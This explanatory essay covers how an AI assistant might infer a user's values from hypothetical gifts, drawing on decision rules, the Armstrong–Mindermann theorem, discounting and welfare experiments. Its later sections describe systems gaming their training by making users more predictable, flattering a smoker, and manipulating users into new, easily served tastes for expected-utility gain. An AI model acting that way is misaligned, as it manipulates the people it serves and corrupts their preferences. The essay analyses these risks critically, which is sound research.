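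The reply addresses the objection that the choices were random, but not the objection that the size of the rates depends on the question. In their own checks, the researchers found that utilities stayed highly correlated when the language, wording or labels changed. But utilities can stay highly correlated even if each one shifts slightly, and on a logarithmic curve those small shifts can become large shifts in the rate. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the related point that a consistent ranking does not establish consistent dollar values.

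An exchange rate can also depend on whether the model was forced to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked the countries again when it couldn't. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could say that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so in 48% to 100% of stated choices. A model may also choose by position. Reusens and colleagues found that one small Llama model always picked the first option, so an exchange rate calculated from its choices wouldn't measure what it values.

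Fitted utilities can still predict more choices of the same kind well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), they predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back, across seven models. But the paper also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so accurate predictions on a questionnaire don't guarantee accurate predictions elsewhere.

An assistant could make the same mistake if it fitted a logarithmic curve to a user's answers about $10 to $60, then used the curve to calculate, to the nearest cent, what she would pay to save a month of work. It should record which rates come from trades she has accepted or refused and which come only from the curve, and ask her before using a curve for anything expensive.

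### Deciding without an answer

When the assistant can't ask, or asking isn't worthwhile, it needs a rule for choosing despite its remaining uncertainty. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* gives an example that distinguishes three such rules. Ann sends a robot to buy her favourite fruit. She likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges, and the robot thinks each is equally likely to be the one she likes. For the same money, it can buy ten of one kind or a basket with one of each. Suppose her utility is the number of pieces she gets of the fruit she likes.

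| Purchase | Average utility | Largest regret | Chance of doing better than the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of one kind | 3.33 | 10 | 1/3 |
| Basket | 1 | 9 | 2/3 |

A robot that maximises expected utility buys ten of one kind, because a one-in-three chance of ten is better on average than one for certain. This assumes that the tenth apple is worth as much to the user as the first. If her utility grew with the square root of the number instead, the expected utilities would be 1.05 and 1, and the robot would have little reason to prefer either option.

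Under *minimax regret*, the robot compares each purchase with the best one it could have made, and picks the purchase whose worst shortfall is smallest. Ten apples fall short by ten if Ann likes bananas. The basket falls short by nine whichever fruit she likes, so the robot buys the basket. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when the robot has no sensible prior, but it also ignores good ones, so the robot would buy the basket even if it were 98% sure that Ann liked apples.

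Under *maximal lotteries*, the robot imagines a rival that shops for Ann in an identical world, and chooses whatever is most likely to do at least as well. The basket wins two times out of three. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea for elections; here, Ann's possible tastes replace the voters. The post proves that a robot following this rule always wants to learn more about her preferences if it can do so for free. But the rule ignores how much better one result is than another. A robot following it would take a certain $10 over a 10% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $100 on average. If the gamble repeats many times, the rule comes closer to maximising expected utility.

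All three rules favor booking the $9 ride. With exact answers, booking gains $0.17 on average, has a largest regret of $0.67 compared with $1 for skipping, and turns out better 60% of the time. Expected utility is the most sensible rule for small purchases like this, since the assistant makes many of them and the gains and losses average out. The choice of rule matters much more for the fruit, but so does asking Ann. If the robot could phone her, it would bring home ten pieces she likes instead of an average of 3.33, and it wouldn't need any of the three rules.

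## Does knowing what someone would do with a gift show what they value?

Even if an assistant could predict exactly how its user would spend any gift of money or time, it might not know what she values. Hypothetical bias and careless answers would no longer matter, because the assistant wouldn't have to rely on what she said, but people sometimes spend money in ways they wish they didn't.

A user who would spend an extra $10 on cigarettes may enjoy smoking and think it worth the risk, or she may regret every pack. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. An assistant that treated its prediction as the user's preference would reorder cigarettes whenever she ran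 low, even if she wanted to quit.

### Why better prediction isn't enough

With Christiano's complete table of what a person would do, an assistant could copy the user exactly, including her smoking. To do better than she would, it needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to drop.

Ordinary machine learning can't supply a model of people's mistakes, because a record of purchases doesn't mark which ones were mistakes. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from their aims is any easier than describing all of their behaviour.

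Most existing methods, like the logistic rule for the cleaning visit, assume that people choose what they like best, apart from some random noise. Noise can explain an occasional careless answer but not a year of daily smoking, so the rule would imply that a daily smoker is very fond of smoking. Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models.

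*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how utilities can fit a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong. It sets the utility U of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the smoker spends 80% of small gifts on cigarettes and saves the other 20%, cigarettes get a utility of ln 0.8 = −0.22 and saving gets ln 0.2 = −1.61. Someone who chose with probability proportional to exp(U) would behave exactly as she does. But these utilities only restate her habits, and they mix what she gets from a cigarette now with what she expects it to lead to later. If a new treatment removed the health risk, predictions based on them could be wrong. The same paper cites work showing that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the data leave preferences partly unknown, so the assistant may be able to predict her next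 purchase without knowing whether she is glad of it.

### Any aim can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a utility function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns her utilities into actions. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An explanation of her behaviour π is any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π. These four pairs all predict that she would spend the $10 on cigarettes:

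| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Smoking more than her health | She picks what is best for her |
| Her health more than smoking | She gives in to cravings |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of habits |
| Avoiding cigarettes above all | She always picks the worst option |

According to the theorem, every possible utility function belongs to some pair that fits her behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce her actual behaviour whatever the utilities are. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since each pair can account for everything she would ever do, including what she says. If she tells the assistant that she wants to quit, that could also fit a planner that always picks the worst option.

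A scientist would normally reject the third and fourth explanations as absurd and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and "she follows a fixed list of habits" needs almost nothing more. Reversing both the utilities and the planner also adds very little code, so a scientist can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible set of aims from its exact opposite.

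The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's errors would have to include details like that. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

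If the assistant assumes nothing about how the user chooses, it risks a large loss. Whatever it does, the user could have aims for which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

But people judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. One example, which an assistant's designers could build in, is that people rarely try to make themselves worse off. An assistant may therefore still be able to learn what a user values, but the theorem shows that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

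Knowing how she reached a decision might also help. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his hand is better. The details of her reasoning could reveal which, if an observer interprets them correctly. An assistant can ask a user for her reasons, but it then has to assume they are her real ones.

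### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues chose their assumptions and estimated preferences and biases at the same time. One of the biases was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person gives much less weight to anything that isn't immediate. An outcome *d* days away counts for

1 / (1 + *kd*)

of its full value, where *k* measures the strength of the bias. With *k* = 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

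An assistant can use the formula to choose a gift question for the smoker. Suppose a pack gives her 6 units of pleasure on the day and 10 units of coughing and regret the day after. With *k* = 1, a pack today is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1, so she buys it. A pack in 30 days is worth 6/31 − 10/32 = −0.12, so she would rather not have it. If she says she would spend a $10 gift on cigarettes if it arrived today but not if it arrived next month, the assistant has some evidence of a temptation she would like to resist.

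The model of Evans and colleagues also allows for false beliefs and two kinds of planning. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee her own temptation. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, a *sophisticated* planner, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program uses a person's movements to calculate a posterior distribution over her utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting, type of planning and amount of random noise.

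They compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen earlier evidence of a preference for the café rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations of the two routes. In another, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's without seeing that evidence. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. In a third, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and reach the café once by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought the person did. A program that simply counted visits would have concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

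The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the last result is compatible with an even split. The travellers were also imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check the inferences against. The experiments show that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, which is useful if people's shared assumptions are right. The method's designers also have to list the possible biases in advance. If the user smokes mainly because her friends do, a program that allows only for false beliefs, discounting and random noise will attribute her smoking to one of those or to her preferences.

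*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that fitting preferences and errors together generally predicted new choices better than fitting either alone. This is encouraging for prediction, but the choices came from language models. Better prediction also wouldn't show which of the four explanations of the smoker is right, because all four would predict equally well.

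*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved a related result about people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose a restaurant is good on 60% of visits, but the user remembers half of her bad visits as good. It will seem good to her 80% of the time. If she misjudges every restaurant this way, an observer who sees only where she eats can't distinguish her from someone with the same starting beliefs who remembers accurately and lives in a town with better restaurants.

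Biechy and colleagues found a test for *confirmation bias*, in which a person discounts evidence against what she already believes. The observer makes one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, while one who is biased enough keeps choosing it. The test does not always work for a fixed bias like the one about restaurants. It would also be wrong for an assistant to deliberately ruin its user's dinners to study her.

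### Receiving something and choosing it

Even a person who makes no mistakes might choose one thing and be better off receiving another. Economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin give the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. But she would be happiest if somebody else gave her all of it. Asking whether she wants someone else to decide wouldn't reveal this, because if she knows she would get everything, agreeing makes her responsible again.

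Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, tested whether feelings such as guilt and pride matter to people when they choose. In their experiment, 2,365 people chose how to divide a few dollars with a partner, such as $2 each or $4 for one and nothing for the other. In other rounds, a computer chose. After each decision, people rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and other feelings. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then converted these estimates into dollars.

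On average, people got $1.03 more value from a less equal division when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. For a more equal division, the difference was $0.37. When people knew which division the computer had rejected, the difference was still $0.76 for a less equal division, but it was too small to distinguish from zero for a more equal one. These estimates assume that outcomes matter to people only because of how they make people feel, which not everyone accepts.

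What someone would buy therefore isn't always what an assistant should give her. Suppose a mother values a free cleaning visit at $55 and new shoes for her children at $50, but choosing the visit over the shoes would cause her $10 worth of guilt. She buys the shoes, because the guilt reduces the value of the visit to $45. An assistant that copied her choice would also buy the shoes, although she would have been $5 better off if the cleaner had just arrived. Her choice shows which option is best for her when she makes the decision, but not how she would feel if the assistant made it.

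The error can go the other way, because people also value deciding for themselves. Bernheim and colleagues asked people about raising the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early from 10% to 30%, to help savers control themselves. Of the respondents, 44.0% thought they would be better off if they chose the higher penalty themselves, and 19.3% thought so if the government imposed it. A smoker might ask the assistant never to order cigarettes, but be angry if it adopted the same rule without asking.

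### How the question changes the answer

People don't think about many of their preferences until something prompts them. One-step hypotheticals are a way to estimate such preferences from how a person would react to a brief prompt, such as a question from a friend. Each prompt has to be the first in its period, so that the person's reaction shows her present attitude and not one that earlier prompts created.

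In Armstrong's example, someone considers what she would pay for a small violin. Her price varies with the time of day and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. An AI that could predict all of these prices perfectly would still have to decide how to use them. Their average is about 5.5, but the AI could reasonably give more weight to the evening prices because there are fewer of them, or decide that her morning self represents her best. It could also treat her liking for handmade things as a real preference or as a passing reaction to a pleasant word.

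The assistant has a reason to prefer her morning answer about the half-hour in the queue, because she would gain that half-hour on Thursday morning. It has no such reason with the violin, which she would own all day. If it has only an evening answer about the half-hour, it can follow Armstrong's suggestion and learn from her other valuations how the time of day affects them. For example, if her evening prices are usually 20% higher than her morning prices and she says $12 in the evening, the assistant should use $10.

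Asking a smoker whether she would spend $10 on cigarettes could do harm by giving her a craving, or it could remind her of her plan to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so asking her to explain herself doesn't avoid the problem.

### Making people easier to predict

Suppose developers reward a system for predicting how users spend gifts. It might be right 60% of the time about a user with varied tastes and 95% of the time about one who always buys the same thing. Mentioning a user's usual brand before each question could make her answers more regular and improve the system's score. If training rewards the system for results across a long series of conversations, it can reinforce any wording that makes her more predictable, even if nobody intends this. A system that learns only from a fixed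 set of old answers can't influence those answers.

Rewarding a system for the smoker's approval creates a different problem, because the system can score well by telling her that one more pack won't hurt. Biechy and colleagues describe this as a loop in which a model that agrees with a user keeps her from seeing evidence against her beliefs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a person with strong confirmation bias has some chance of staying with a worse option forever.

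Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. A system could gain from creating a new taste even if it were nearly sure that the taste wasn't genuine. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of utility by serving a user's present aims, but could instead persuade her to want something very easy to provide. There is a 1% chance that the new aim really counts as hers, which would give 1,000 units, and a 99% chance that it doesn't, which would give 95. The expected utility of persuading her is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 95 ≈ 104, so a system that maximised expected utility would do it.

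A system that knows the smoker's aims better still has an incentive to interfere. If she really wants to quit, a system that maximised her utility could gain by making her choices for her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. Developers can reduce the danger by inferring preferences from data that the system can't influence, such as what she did last year, as *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests. But the system then learns what she valued last year, and her values may have changed since.

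### Small trades, endorsed uses and large choices

One reply to these objections is to use gift questions only for small trades that the user makes often. Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors can work in narrow domains. A user who pays to skip a queue soon finds out whether it was worth the money, and a mistake costs her a few dollars. The assistant still needs the normative assumption that she isn't systematically wrong about queues, but that is safe for most people. In the queue case, this largely answers the goal-inference argument and the theorem about aims and errors.

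It doesn't answer them for the smoker, since cigarettes are also a small purchase that she makes often. It also doesn't rule out the effects of choosing, which were large in the experiment compared with the few dollars at stake. Skipping a queue probably causes less guilt than leaving a partner with nothing, though. A system that helps with many small purchases also has many chances to influence her habits.

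The assistant can also ask which uses she endorses: "Looking back in a month, which of these would you be glad you had spent the money on?" This question is the best reply to the smoker's case. *Learning (meta-)preferences* treats an influence on a decision as a bias only if the person herself regards it as one at some level. Someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy would defend her choice, so the assistant shouldn't correct it, even if it looks inconsistent.

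But her endorsement is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies. The assistant has to assume that what she says on reflection is a better guide to her values than what she buys. That seems right when she regrets smoking, but some addicts sincerely want to continue, even though they wish they had never started. Asking also gives the assistant another way to influence her, because its choice of questions can affect what she endorses. Developers could limit this by fixing the wording in advance and not rewarding the assistant for any particular answer.

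For large choices, such as changing jobs or moving house, the assistant should provide information and let the user decide. This protects her from the assistant's worst errors about her aims and from being overridden for her own good. But she can still make her own mistakes, and she still has the strain of choosing. In surveys by Bernheim and colleagues, 58% of people said they avoided financial decisions because thinking about them caused negative emotions, and about 80% thought their finances would be better if they spent more time on them. The assistant could also still influence her through the options it shows and their order.

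Many small choices can also add up to a large one. At $10 a day, cigarettes cost a user $3,650 a year, and their effect on her health matters far more than the money. Whether to quit is therefore her decision, even though each pack is cheap enough for the assistant to buy without asking. It should ask her once whether she wants cigarettes on the shopping list, do as she says, and make it easy for her to change her mind.
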